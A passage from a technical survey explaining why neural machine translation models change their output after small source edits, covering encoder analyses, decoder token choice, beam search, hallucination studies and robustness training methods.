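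All the models had many typo neurons in the middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in the early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had more in the late layers. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the models correct typos at different stages, either while combining word pieces or while preparing the output.

Setting these neurons to zero in Gemma 2 lowered its accuracy more than doing the same to random neurons:

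| Parameters | Definitions | All neurons | Without random neurons | Without typo neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Correct | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| 2 billion | One typo | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| 9 billion | Correct | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| 9 billion | One typo | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| 27 billion | Correct | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 27 billion | One typo | 95% | 94% | 91% |

Accuracy fell at least as much on correct definitions as on misspelled ones. In the smallest model, it fell by 16 points on correct definitions and 13 on misspelled ones. The neurons matter to the task, but they don't seem to specialise in typos. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that they also process grammar and word structure.

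As with the heads, a neuron's strong reaction to a typo can be a sign of damage. The researchers compared 100 misspelled definitions that Gemma 2 answered correctly with 100 that it got wrong. In the two larger models, more of the typo neurons were in the early layers when the answer was wrong. In all three models, more were between 20% and 40% of the way through the network when the answer was right. Repair could plausibly happen in those layers, but the researchers didn't test whether the neurons there caused the correct answers.

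### Measurements in translation encoders

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence from translation models in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*. They studied the encoders of OPUS-MT, M2M100, mBART and NLLB, using English and French speeches from the European Parliament. They put one wrong article, one wrong preposition or one noun with the wrong number into each sentence, then compared the hidden states of the wrong and correct words after every encoder layer.

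The distance generally fell from layer to layer, except for wrong prepositions, where it fell at first and rose again in the deeper layers. These encoders therefore mostly reduced the difference at the changed word rather than amplifying it.

The distance was one minus the centred kernel alignment, the similarity score that Chan and colleagues used for language models. This score compares the pattern of similarities among many words rather than individual pairs of vectors. The overall size of the hidden states doesn't affect the score, so their growth can't distort the result. But a shift that is the same for all the wrong words doesn't affect it either, so a low distance doesn't mean the hidden states are identical.

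A second experiment suggests that the encoders kept some trace of the error. Issam and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect from a word's hidden state whether the word was wrong. The classifiers improved through roughly the first half of the encoder and then generally stayed level. If the encoder had fully replaced the wrong word with the correct one, the classifiers should have become worse.

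Error detection depended on the source language. For nouns with the wrong grammatical number, the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.48 in English-to-Spanish models and 0.84 in French-to-Spanish ones. French articles and adjectives usually agree with the noun, so the surrounding words make the mistake easier to detect.

Attention supplied some of this context. Issam and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time to find those that moved a wrong word closer to its correct form. For article errors in English, these heads gave most of their weight to adjectives, nouns and names. In French, where most adjectives follow the noun, they attended mainly to nouns. A person would check these same words to choose the right article.

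The errors still made the translations slightly worse. From English to Spanish, one error per sentence lowered COMET by 0.66 to 1.36 points. Preposition errors caused the largest loss in three of the four models, which fits with their distance growing again in the deeper layers, although the differences between error types were small.

Distances can fall without the encoder detecting and correcting mistakes. As Issam and colleagues point out, the wrong and the correct word have the same grammatical function and the same neighbours, so their hidden states should become more alike as the encoder mixes in context. Two correct words with different meanings might converge for the same reason, which would be harmful if the writer meant the new word. For example, an encoder that treated "women" as a mistake for "men" would erase a real change in meaning.

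This convergence was stronger in models that Issam and colleagues fine-tuned on such errors. In most cases, the distance in the deeper layers fell almost to zero, and classifiers on those layers became worse at detecting errors. Fine-tuning on correct sentences didn't have this effect. Encoders can therefore learn to repair errors, but ordinary translation models only partly repair them.

These measurements cover only the changed word, but the most puzzling mistranslations affect unchanged words. In the Go sentence, the hidden state for *buwei* could become more like that for *bupa* in every layer while the hidden state for *kunnan* moved further from its original value. Xu and colleagues assume that such movement spreads through the encoder, but they didn't measure it.

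*Visual Cues and Error Correction for Translation Robustness* (2021) compares the hidden states of clean and noisy sentences by averaging their cosine similarity over all words, including the untouched ones. It reports that training a model to correct errors makes the states more similar. However, the average does not separate untouched words from misspelled ones, and it covers only the encoder's last layer. No study appears to have followed the untouched words of a source sentence through a translation encoder layer by layer, so the evidence that their differences grow with depth still comes from other kinds of model.

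## How the decoder turns the change into a different sentence

A changed source word can shift the encoder's hidden states by a small or large amount, but the translation is made of discrete words. The decoder can turn a small shift into a different word because it chooses one token at each step and discards the alternatives. It then adds that token to the target prefix, which influences every later choice.

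### Choosing a token

Let $h$ be the decoder's final hidden state at one step, and let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the learned output vectors of two candidate tokens. Leaving out a constant, each token's score is the product of its vector with $h$. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities in such a way that

$$\log p_a - \log p_b = (w_a - w_b)\cdot h$$

If changing a source word moves the decoder's hidden state $h$ by $\delta$, the gap between the scores of tokens $a$ and $b$ changes by $(w_a - w_b)\cdot\delta$. Only the part of $\delta$ along $w_a - w_b$ affects this gap, and the higher-scoring token changes when the shift is large enough to reverse the gap's sign.

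Suppose that after "They are not afraid", the model gives "of" a probability of 0.42 and "to" a probability of 0.40. The gap in log-probability is $\log(0.42/0.40) = 0.049$. A shift of 0.06 in favour of "to" changes the probabilities to 0.410 for "of" and 0.414 for "to". Neither probability changes by more than 1.5 percentage points, but a system that always takes the most probable token now writes "to" instead of "of".

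If the two probabilities were 0.90 and 0.05, the gap would be 2.89, and reversing the choice would take a shift 59 times as large. Whether a perturbation changes a word therefore depends on both how far the hidden state moves and how close the model already was to choosing another word. A changed word alone is not evidence that the earlier layers amplified the perturbation.

A long translation also has more places where a reversal can happen. In the synonym test of Cheng and colleagues, about 70% of the translations changed. A 27-word translation would have the same chance of changing if each word had an independent 4.3% chance. Real choices are not independent, but the calculation shows that most translations can change somewhere even if near-ties are uncommon.

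Once the prefixes differ, so do the likely continuations. "Afraid of" needs a noun or a gerund next, so "difficulties" fits, but "afraid to" needs a verb. "Make" becomes the likely continuation, and "difficulties" loses its most natural place. A decoder that writes from left to right cannot go back and replace "to", so "difficulties" could disappear from the translation even if the hidden state for *kunnan* (difficulties) hardly changed.

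One could check this by forcing the model to write "to" while it translates the original sentence with *bupa*. If "difficulties" still disappeared from the translation, the prefix alone would explain the omission. Cheng and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Beam search

Beam search postpones the decision by keeping several partial translations. Suppose that "difficulties" has a probability of 0.9 after "of", while "make" has a probability of only 0.5 after "to":

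| | Original source | Perturbed source |
|---|---|---|
| "of" | 0.420 | 0.410 |
| "to" | 0.400 | 0.414 |
| "of difficulties" | 0.378 | 0.369 |
| "to make" | 0.200 | 0.207 |

A greedy decoder, which picks one token at a time, switches from "of" to "to" when the input changes. Beam search with a beam of two keeps both tokens, compares the longer sequences, and outputs "of difficulties" for both the original and the changed input.

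Beam search moves the threshold to the comparison between longer sequences rather than removing it. If two complete translations have probabilities of 0.021 and 0.020, the gap between their log probabilities is again 0.049. Small shifts now add up, so a shift of 0.005 at each of ten tokens is enough to reverse the order. The system then replaces the whole translation, including words at which no single shift was large. Beam search also has a second threshold at the edge of the beam. In a beam of two, a partial translation that drops from second place to third is permanently discarded. The translation of the Go sentence changed even though Cheng and colleagues used beam search.

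Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* that even narrow beams find high-probability translations, but that the models generally spread too much probability across possible sentences. The more sentences share the probability, the more often two of them should be nearly tied, though the study did not test perturbed sources.

A wider beam does not reliably solve the problem. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, identified the translation that a Transformer rated most probable for each sentence of an English–German test set. Beam search missed it in most cases, even with a beam size of 100. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty one. Beam search returns only the best of the candidates it kept, and a small change in the input can alter which candidates it keeps.

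### Disturbing the source or the prefix

The prefix can only spread a change if the decoder depends on it heavily. He, Tan and Qin (2019), in *Hard but Robust, Easy but Sensitive*, measured this dependence by damaging the input of either the encoder or the decoder. They used Transformers for German, Romanian and Chinese, each paired with English in both directions, and three kinds of noise:

- They deleted random tokens.
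- They replaced the embeddings of random tokens with noise.
- They swapped neighbouring tokens.

At every step, they gave the decoder the human translation up to that point instead of its own output. To damage the decoder's input, they added noise to this correct prefix. This prevents one wrong prediction from causing the next, so the experiment measures only the direct effect of the noise.

For all three kinds of noise, damaging the decoder's input lowered translation quality more than damaging the encoder's input. Deleting a token close to the one being predicted did more harm than deleting one further back. He, Tan and Qin attribute this to the decoder's resemblance to an ordinary language model, which can often guess the next word from the last few.

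They then compared the Transformer with a non-autoregressive model, which writes all the tokens of a translation at once and so has no prefix to read. This time they deleted tokens in three places, including the encoder's output:

| Where the tokens were deleted | One token at a time | All tokens at once |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder input | Most harmful | Least harmful |
| Encoder input | Second | Most harmful |
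| Encoder output | Least harmful | Second |

In both designs, deleting a source token before the encoder did more harm than deleting the corresponding hidden state after it. After encoding, the hidden states of the neighbouring words probably carry some of the deleted word's information. Deleting the word before encoding removes that information and also disturbs the neighbouring hidden states.

These results are hard to explain if the source embedding layer is the whole cause. A substitution in the source enters the model through that layer, but its effect on the translation also depends on how the decoder works. When the decoder can read a prefix, the model is less sensitive to the source than to its other input. Without a prefix, it is more sensitive to the source, even though the source still enters through an embedding layer. This reversal compares the two inputs within each design,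 so it doesn't show that non-autoregressive models are more sensitive to typos overall.

The experiment probably understates the effect of source noise in ordinary use. A decoder given a correct prefix can often predict the next word even when the source is damaged. In normal translation, a damaged source leads to wrong words in the prefix, which makes the next word harder to predict.

Zeng and Xiong (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Adversarial Attack on NMT*, obtained the opposite ranking. They replaced words in the source, in the prefix, or in both with words of similar meaning, using the model's gradients to pick harmful replacements. They also supplied the prefix from the human translation, and measured how often a Transformer predicted the next word correctly:

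| Accuracy | English–Chinese | Chinese–English | English–Japanese | Japanese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 71.2% | 78.8% | 60.4% | 62.3% |
| Prefix changed | 61.3% | 64.0% | 52.7% | 52.6% |
| Source changed | 55.8% | 61.9% | 50.2% | 52.0% |
| Both changed | 46.6% | 46.6% | 40.6% | 40.8% |

Changing the source did more harm in every translation direction, although the difference was only 0.6 points from Japanese to English. Both studies include Chinese and English, so the choice of languages can't fully explain the disagreement. The type of noise is a more likely reason. Deleting or swapping tokens breaks the local word order the decoder relies on, while replacing a word with one of similar meaning mostly leaves it intact.

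A real prefix is closer to the second case, because the decoder's own mistakes are usually fluent. So the decoder's input may be the more sensitive one only for noise that rarely occurs there. But Zeng and Xiong also found that a wrong prefix lowered accuracy by 8 to 15 points even when the source was intact. When both the source and the prefix contained errors, the two losses roughly added up. This happens when a typo in the source has already led to a wrong word in the translation.

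### Changes near the start of the translation

If wrong words in the prefix cause further errors, an early mistake should do more damage than a late one. Zeng and Xiong tested this by replacing words around ten points spread evenly from the start of the sentence to the end. When they changed the prefix, accuracy rose steadily as the changes moved towards the end. This is partly because an early mistake is in the prefix for more of the later predictions. In a translation of 20 words, a wrong third word is in the prefix for 17 later predictions, and a wrong 18th word for only two.

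Their experiment on the source is more informative, because the model generated its own translations. BLEU was lowest when the changes were near the start of the source sentence and rose as they moved towards the end, probably because early source words tend to correspond to early words of the translation. The cross-attention weights are consistent with this: for the first token of the translation, they were largest on words near the start of the source.

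To test the explanation, Zeng and Xiong chose which source words to replace in three ways and compared the English–Chinese translations:

| How they chose the source words | BLEU |
|---|---|
| By the size of the gradient at the word's embedding | 22.2 |
| At random | 19.2 |
| By the attention that the first output token gives to the word | 17.4 |

Replacing the words most closely tied to the start of the translation did the most damage, though only 1.8 points more than replacing random words. Words near the start may matter for other reasons, for example because they often include the subject. But choosing words by the gradient at the embedding did less damage than choosing them at random, so where a word enters the translation seems to have mattered more than its gradient.

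Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022) also found the position effect in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*. They took 200 Romanian sentences that a model had translated well into English and inserted a single "unknown" token, which stands for anything outside the vocabulary, into each. They then computed BLEU between the old and new translations. BLEU was lowest, at about 30, when the token came early, and rose as the token moved towards the end.

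The unknown token itself must have been the main cause of the damage. An early insertion also shifts more of the other words, which could have caused the damage by itself, but when Tang and colleagues inserted the common Romanian word *e* in the same places, it shifted the other words just as far and did much less harm. An Estonian–English model was less affected by the same insertions, and its BLEU stayed above 50. The Romanian–English model was trained on noisier data, which may explain the difference.

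### Hallucination under perturbation

In the extreme case, the new translation has nothing to do with the source. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from an English–Chinese Transformer trained on 18 million sentence pairs. The source text says that Republicans Abroad are not running a similar election, that they will have no delegates at the convention, and that recent elections have emphasised the value of each vote. The model translated this well, but after the researchers removed five letters, so that the text began "Repulicans Abroad ar not runing a simila election", the model wrote in Chinese that administrators may keep or delete any content in the comments they manage.

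That translation is a hallucination, meaning its content is detached from the source. It reads like a notice from a website's comment section, but the typos have nothing to do with comments.

Agarwal, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, devised the usual test for such cases. They translated a sentence, inserted one token into the source, and translated it again. They compared translations with an adjusted form of BLEU that runs from 0 to 1 and counts only single words and pairs of words. A case counts as a hallucination if it meets two conditions:

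- The translation of the original sentence scores above 0.09 against the human reference, which excludes sentences that the model could not translate anyway.
- The new translation scores below 0.01 against the old one, so the two have almost no words in common.

According to *Hallucination*, a web summary of the study, the researchers could make a recurrent German–English network hallucinate on 73% of the sentences when it took the most probable token at each step, and on 48% when it used beam search, which keeps several candidates. A very small Transformer hallucinated about 15% of the time.

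For these figures, the researchers tried common, rare and intermediate tokens as well as punctuation marks, in several positions, and counted a sentence if any of these attempts succeeded. The high rates therefore show how easily someone can find a harmful insertion, not that one stray token ruins half of all translations.

The same summary describes an attempt to stop the hallucinations by making the network more stable. The researchers replaced its recurrent cells with a type that mathematically cannot behave chaotically. If chaos had caused the hallucinations, there should have been fewer of them, but there were considerably more. The new cells may have differed from the old ones in other relevant ways, but the result is a further reason to doubt that chaos inside the network is responsible. The explanation based on the choice of tokens and the growing prefix does not require chaotic layers.

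### Memorised sentences

Some sentences are much more vulnerable than others. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, proposed that these are the sentences a model has memorised. They measured memorisation by comparing models that had seen a training example with models that had not:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \mathbb{E}\left[M_i \mid i \text{ in training set}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[M_i \mid i \text{ not in training set}\right]$$

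Here $M_i$ is the quality of the translation of sentence $i$, measured for example with chrF. A high value means that the model translates the sentence well only if it has seen that sentence, while a low value means that it can translate it from what it has learned elsewhere.

To estimate these values, they trained ten German–English Transformers, each on about 101,000 sentence pairs drawn at random from a set of 160,000. They then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones from the rest. They inserted each of 30 common tokens at the beginning of every sentence, where insertions cause hallucinations most reliably, and counted the hallucinations:

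| Measure of quality | Memorised sentences affected | Random sentences affected |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 51 | 1 |
| BLEU | 42 | 2 |
| Exact match with the reference | 8 | 4 |

When memorisation was measured with chrF, the memorised sentences produced 431 hallucinations in at most 3,000 attempts, and the random ones produced one. The difference was smaller with exact matches, which are a much coarser measure. The number of hallucinations also rose with the degree of memorisation.

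A plausible mechanism is that the model recognises a memorised sentence as a whole and reproduces the stored translation. One extra token at the start can prevent this recognition, and the model then has little general knowledge to use instead. Raunak and colleagues found that cross-attention was more concentrated for memorised sentences than for random ones, and that more of it went to the last source token (35% against 25%). This would make sense if the decoder mainly has to identify the sentence, because it would then depend less on information from each word.

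The test may count some harmless cases because it compares the new translation with the old one and not with the source. Suppose the human translation of a memorised sentence is very free. The model first reproduces it, then after the insertion writes a literal translation that shares almost no words with it. The test would count this as a hallucination even though the second version may be more faithful. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, likewise note that this kind of test doesn't directly measure detachment from the source.

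The experiment also covers only sentences from the training data. Most text people translate is new to the model, so memorisation of whole sentences can't explain ordinary sensitivity to a synonym or a typo, although the model may have memorised shorter phrases.

### Whether the decoder ignores the source

A common explanation for hallucinations is that the decoder neglects the source and simply continues its own text. To test this, researchers need to divide the responsibility for each predicted token between the source and the prefix. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a method called layer-wise relevance propagation to the Transformer. The method starts from the score of the chosen token and works backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the inputs in proportion to their positive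 contributions. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron, they get 75%, 25% and nothing. At step $t$, the shares of all the source tokens $x_i$ and prefix tokens $y_j$ add up to one:

$$\sum_i R_t(x_i) + \sum_{j<t} R_t(y_j) = 1$$

The first token depends entirely on the source, because there is no prefix yet. In an English–French Transformer, the source's share of the influence on each new token fell as the translation grew longer.

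Voita and colleagues next gave the decoder the beginning of an unrelated French sentence as its prefix. The source's share dropped sharply at every position, even when the unrelated prefix was a single token. They interpreted this as the model's tendency to fall into a mode where it mostly continues the prefix and makes little use of the source.

Training may make the decoder rely more on the prefix. During training, the decoder reads prefixes from human translations, but when it translates, it reads its own, which can contain mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) found it partly responsible for hallucinations on unfamiliar kinds of text. They reduced these hallucinations with minimum risk training, which scores whole translations that the model produces. When Voita and colleagues gave their models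 unrelated prefixes, the one trained this way kept a larger source share than the others.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, using a different measure of contributions. They inserted an unknown token into the prefix of a German–English model and selected the cases in which the translation changed almost completely. The model largely ignored the source in those cases.

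Both studies disturbed the prefix, however. A typo disturbs the source, and the prefix goes wrong only if the decoder writes something wrong. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues therefore examined hallucinations that the model produced by itself after they had changed the source. They deleted letters, capitalised words, or inserted a token at the start, and collected 2,200 pairs of a good translation and a hallucination. They then used relevance propagation to test three hypotheses:

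| Hypothesis about hallucinations | Result |
|---|---|
| The source contributes less than usual | It contributed slightly more, by about 0.1 |
| Only a few source tokens contribute much | Supported |
| The same source tokens contribute at every step | Supported, with the largest difference |

In a normal translation, the important source words change as the decoder moves through the sentence. In the hallucinations, they hardly changed from one output token to the next, and tokens near the start of the source were unusually important. The hallucinations differed from normal translations by two to three standard deviations in how little the important words changed, and by about one in how strongly importance was concentrated on a few tokens.

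So the decoder still uses a perturbed source, but in much the same way for every word it writes, which can't produce a faithful translation of a whole sentence. The studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because an unrelated prefix gives the decoder a fluent but wrong context that it didn't generate itself, and the best continuation of that context may have little to do with the source.

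The evidence for concentration is weaker than the evidence for lack of movement. Tang and colleagues found that contributions were spread over more source tokens in bad translations, with an average entropy of 3.91 compared with 3.51 in good ones. However, they used a different attribution method from Xu, Agrawal and colleagues and treated all translations with very low human ratings as hallucinations. Entropy can also be higher because a sentence is longer, an effect that Xu, Agrawal and colleagues avoided by comparing sentences of 30 tokens each. The finding about movement is compatible with both studies, because contributions can remain static whether they are spread over many tokens or few.

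The static pattern also occurs when nobody has altered the source. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues trained a small classifier on their perturbed examples and used it to find natural hallucinations in two sets of translations that annotators had labelled. F1 scores, here on a scale to 100, show how much each feature contributed:

| Features of the classifier | German–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
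| All | 81.2 | 86.4 |
| Without the shares of the first and last source tokens | 74.4 | 85.3 |
| Without the measure of movement | 50.7 | 58.3 |

The static pattern of contributions is a good indicator of hallucination, but it may be a result of the first wrong tokens rather than a cause. Once the decoder has started to write about website comments, no word in a sentence about elections corresponds to the next token, so we wouldn't expect the contributions to move along the source. To test this, researchers would have to change the contributions during translation and see whether the hallucination stops.

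### Larger and newer models

Guerreiro and colleagues repeated the perturbation test on larger systems. They used three sizes of M2M-100, an encoder–decoder model for 100 languages, and SMaLL100, a compact model that learned from the largest of them. They also included the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023. They misspelled words, changed capital letters or inserted a common token at the start of English sentences, and had the models translate them into 31 languages. The table gives the average share of hallucinations, with the languages grouped by how much training data exists for them:

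| Model | Little data | Medium | Much data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 0.213% | 0.009% | 0.017% |
| M2M-100, 418 million parameters | 0.261% | 0.140% | 0% |
| M2M-100, 1.2 billion | 0.083% | 0.035% | 0% |
| M2M-100, 12 billion | 0.296% | 0.017% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.059% | 0.183% | 0% |

For languages with a lot of training data, the problem had almost disappeared. It remained in some languages with less data, but the average rate was below 0.3% in every group. These rates are not directly comparable with the 48% and 73% for the recurrent network, because Guerreiro and colleagues tested only sentences that all the models translated well and did not search for the most harmful token. But they used the same kinds of perturbation as Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, who still collected thousands of cases from an English–Chinese model.

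Model size alone doesn't explain the low rates, since the largest M2M-100 model hallucinated more often than the middle one in languages with little data. The quality of the original translation was also a poor predictor of hallucination, so a model can translate a sentence very well and still hallucinate after a small change to it.

ChatGPT failed differently, often by writing in the wrong language, adding material, or replying that it could not translate the sentence. Most of these failures disappeared when the researchers requested another translation of the same perturbed sentence. ChatGPT picked its tokens partly at random, so the same input could produce different translations. Some of its apparent sensitivity to perturbations must have come from this randomness, which can also change the choice between two nearly tied tokens.

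For newer language models, some evidence comes from hallucinations on unaltered text. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports 2,178 English sentences that led to hallucinations when translated into Chinese. Only between 5 and 19 of them also did so in another target language. The failures therefore depended on the target language as well as the source sentence, since a problem with processing the source alone should have caused hallucinations in many languages. The study doesn't measure how often a small change to the source triggers these failures.

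## What retraining experiments show about the causes

Researchers have tried many ways to make translation models less sensitive, and each also tests a proposed cause. If retraining changes how one stage works and sensitivity falls, that stage influences the problem, but the problem may start elsewhere. For example, an encoder that learns to repair misspelled words makes the model less sensitive even if the tokenizer caused the problem.

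### Adversarial stability training

Cheng and colleagues trained their recurrent network on pairs of sentences, an original $x$ and a perturbed copy $x'$, with the same human translation $y$. They minimised the sum of three losses:

- The ordinary loss, $-\log P(y \mid x)$, makes the human translation probable for the original sentence.
- The loss on perturbed inputs, $-\log P(y \mid x')$, makes the same translation probable for the perturbed sentence.
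- The encoder-similarity loss pushes the encoder to produce similar hidden states for original and perturbed sentences.

The encoder-similarity loss needs a second network, a discriminator, which takes the hidden states for one sentence and estimates whether that sentence is an original or a perturbed copy. Training improves the discriminator's guesses while adjusting the encoder to make them worse. By the end, the discriminator did no better than chance, so perturbed sentences as a group no longer looked different from originals. But $x$ and $x'$ could still have different hidden states, because the discriminator never compared the two directly.

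The researchers trained one model with replaced words and another with noise in the embeddings. For the first, they replaced 20% of the words in each sentence, favouring words with similar embeddings:

$$P(\text{replacement } w \text{ for } x_i) \propto e^{\cos(x_i,\, w)}$$

The preference for similar replacement words is weak. A word with a cosine similarity of 1 to the original is only 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as an unrelated word with a similarity of 0. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, nearly all the replacements must therefore have been unrelated words. For the second model, the researchers added slight Gaussian noise to every embedding.

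When a synonym replaced *zhongguo* (China) in the headline about electronic banking, both models kept the banks and the date in their translations. The model trained with embedding noise gave the same translation for both versions.

### Small noise and whole words

The two kinds of training noise had quite different effects when Cheng and colleagues edited the test sentences. The percentages show how much of its own score on unedited text each model lost:

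| Test sentences | Ordinary training | Embedding noise | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 41.38 | 44.44 | 43.57 |
| Five words replaced | 21.03 (−49%) | 24.57 (−45%) | 30.42 (−30%) |
| Five words deleted | 28.65 (−31%) | 30.90 (−30%) | 31.77 (−27%) |
| Five words swapped with a neighbour | 32.96 (−20%) | 35.81 (−19%) | 36.16 (−17%) |

Training with noise added to the embeddings raised every score but barely changed the percentage lost when the input changed. The model translated better in general but was almost as sensitive as before. Training with replaced words made models much less sensitive, mainly when the test also replaced words.

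Two later studies of Transformers found the same pattern when the embedding noise pointed in the most harmful direction instead of a random one. When Cheng, Jiang and Macherey replaced 15% of the test words with similar ones, the ordinary Transformer lost 20% of its BLEU score, and one trained with harmful embedding noise lost 19%. A Transformer trained with word replacements, as in adversarial stability training, lost 16%.

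Takase and Kiyono (2021), in *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, compared several kinds of training noise in a large English–German Transformer. They then replaced 10% of the test words with random ones:

| Noise used in training | Unedited text | 10% of words replaced | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.88 | 17.80 | 34% |
| Harmful embedding noise | 27.34 | 18.08 | 34% |
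| Some embeddings set to zero | 27.52 | 18.56 | 33% |
| Random words | 27.57 | 18.93 | 31% |
| Words with similar embeddings | 27.37 | 23.13 | 15% |

Training with embedding noise makes a model less sensitive to small changes in each word's embedding. If sensitivity close to the original word caused most of the damage, this training should have helped. It hardly did, so the damage probably depends more on how the model handles the new word's embedding, which is much further away.

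That embedding also represents a real word with its own meaning. Using replaced words trains the model to ignore a word that doesn't fit its context and infer the original. This helps when the word is a mistake, but it could also remove an unusual word that the writer intended. The tests can't detect this problem because they score the output against a translation of the original sentence.

### Repairing the output of self-attention

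Xu and colleagues designed their method to limit the spread of noise from unusual words. During training, they replaced 10% of the source words with made-up words. Each made-up word is one of 10,000 extra rows in the embedding table and has no spelling. These rows start with random values and change during training like any other embedding.

The researchers then added a small feed-forward network, the noise adaptation layer, after self-attention in each encoder layer. If $c_l$ is the output of self-attention in layer $l$ for the original sentence and $c'_l$ is the output for the perturbed one, the new layer learns to minimise

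$$\sum_{l} \left\| c_l - \text{NAL}(c'_l) \right\|^2$$

averaged over the training sentences. This loss covers every position, so it also penalises changes at the words that nobody touched. Unlike the discriminator in adversarial stability training, it compares each perturbed sentence directly with its own original.

They perturbed the decoder in a similar but milder way. For 10% of the target words, they replaced the embedding with the average of its three nearest neighbours.

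In Chinese-to-English translation, the full method raised average BLEU from 45.00 to 46.01 on news and from 22.41 to 24.04 on social media posts. The gain was larger on social media, as one would expect if the method helps with unusual words.

Switching the layers off at test time lowered the BLEU score on the social media posts by 1.19, almost three quarters of the gain. The drop is unlikely to have happened because other parts of the network had adapted to the new layers, since during training the output of these layers entered only their own loss, and no later layer received it. The result is good evidence that correcting the output of self-attention improves translations of noisy text. But Xu and colleagues ran this test only on social media posts, so the layers might improve translations of clean text just as much.

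Removing the layers and training self-attention itself to give similar outputs for both sentences reduced the improvement by at least 0.4 BLEU. Replacing the layers with a discriminator also worked less well on all three social media test sets, perhaps because a discriminator doesn't compare the sentences pair by pair.

Made-up words improved the translations nearly twice as much as random real words, similar words or Gaussian noise did. Setting embeddings to zero made the translations worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise and similar words are too mild to imitate real noise, and that random real words appear in sentences where they make no sense, which spoils their embeddings, but they didn't test this explanation. Their results also conflict with those of Takase and Kiyono, who found similar words far more useful than random ones, although the two studies used different languages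 and different test noise.

The benefit was much smaller for a strong system. Xu and colleagues trained a Chinese–English model on 25 million sentence pairs instead of 1.25 million, and it scored 39.01 on the same social media posts. Fine-tuning on 125,000 social media examples raised this to 40.56, and adding their method raised it to 40.82. More data can apparently provide most of the improvement. Peters and Martins also found that newer models are fairly robust without such training.

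### Encoder or decoder

Cheng and colleagues removed their training losses one at a time. Removing the encoder-similarity loss lowered BLEU by 0.64, and removing the loss on perturbed inputs lowered it by 1.66. They present the first loss as training the encoder and the second as guiding the decoder, so the result might suggest that the decoder matters more.

The loss on perturbed inputs adjusts the encoder and the decoder together, so its effect can't be assigned to either one alone. The differences in scores were also measured on unedited sentences, so they show what each loss contributes to translation in general, not to robustness.

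Cheng, Jiang and Macherey perturbed the two sides separately. Their method, training with doubly adversarial inputs, first picks a quarter of the source positions at random. For each one, a language model proposes ten words that fit the context. The method chooses the word $w$ that moves the embedding most nearly in the direction that increases the model's error:

$$x'_i = \arg\max_{w}\; \cos\big(e(w) - e(x_i),\; g_i\big)$$

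where $e(x_i)$ is the embedding of the original word and $g_i$ is the gradient of the error at that embedding. The method then replaces half the words in the target prefix in a similar way, preferring those with strong attention links to the changed source words. The model must still produce the correct translation, so it practises continuing after mistakes like those that a damaged source might cause.

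When 15% of the test words changed, this training reduced the relative loss from 20% to 15%. BLEU between the old and new translations rose from 52.5 to 60.7. The separate contributions were:

| Training | BLEU on unedited text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 44.59 |
| With the language model's loss added | 45.08 |
| Also with source replacements | 45.23 |
| Also with target replacements instead | 46.26 |
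| With both | 46.95 |

Damaging the prefix helped much more than damaging the source. This fits the earlier evidence that wrong words in the prefix cause further errors, since a model makes such mistakes even on clean sentences. But these scores, too, come from unedited text. Which kind of damage helps more also varies between datasets. In *Prediction Difference Regularization against Perturbation for Neural Machine Translation*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2022) found that perturbing the decoder's input contributed more than perturbing the encoder's input for English–Romanian, but less for English–German.

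Tests on noisy text suggest that the sensitivity comes largely from the encoder. When Xu and colleagues applied their method to both the encoder and the decoder, translation scores rose by 1.63 points on Chinese social media and 1.01 points on news. When they applied it to the encoder alone, scores rose by 1.40 and 0.38 points. The decoder part therefore mostly improved translation of ordinary text.

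Issam and colleagues fine-tuned translation models on sentences with one grammatical error each, keeping different parts of the network fixed. Fine-tuning only the encoder made the models about as robust as fine-tuning the whole network, but fine-tuning only the decoder or only cross-attention did not.

The experiment also included a control that most of these studies lack, a model fine-tuned on correct versions of the same sentences. Before fine-tuning, a wrong article lowered the COMET score of the OPUS English-to-Spanish model by 1.00 point. The drop was 0.84 after fine-tuning on correct sentences and 0.06 after fine-tuning on sentences with errors. The errors, rather than the additional training or the parliamentary vocabulary, must have produced nearly all of the improvement.

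Encoders can therefore learn to handle grammatical errors more easily than decoders can. This seems natural because an encoder can compare the wrong word with the surrounding words before the decoder starts generating the translation. The result doesn't show that the encoder causes the sensitivity, and it may not extend to typos or changes of meaning.

### Changing only the embeddings

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Joint Textual and Phonetic Embedding*, blame the embedding layer in particular. They argue that two words with different meanings may have very different embeddings, and that later layers amplify the error. In one example, a Chinese sentence reports that 109 people have been found dead. When *yòu* (again) replaced *yǒu* (have), a Transformer produced "the hpv has been found dead so far".

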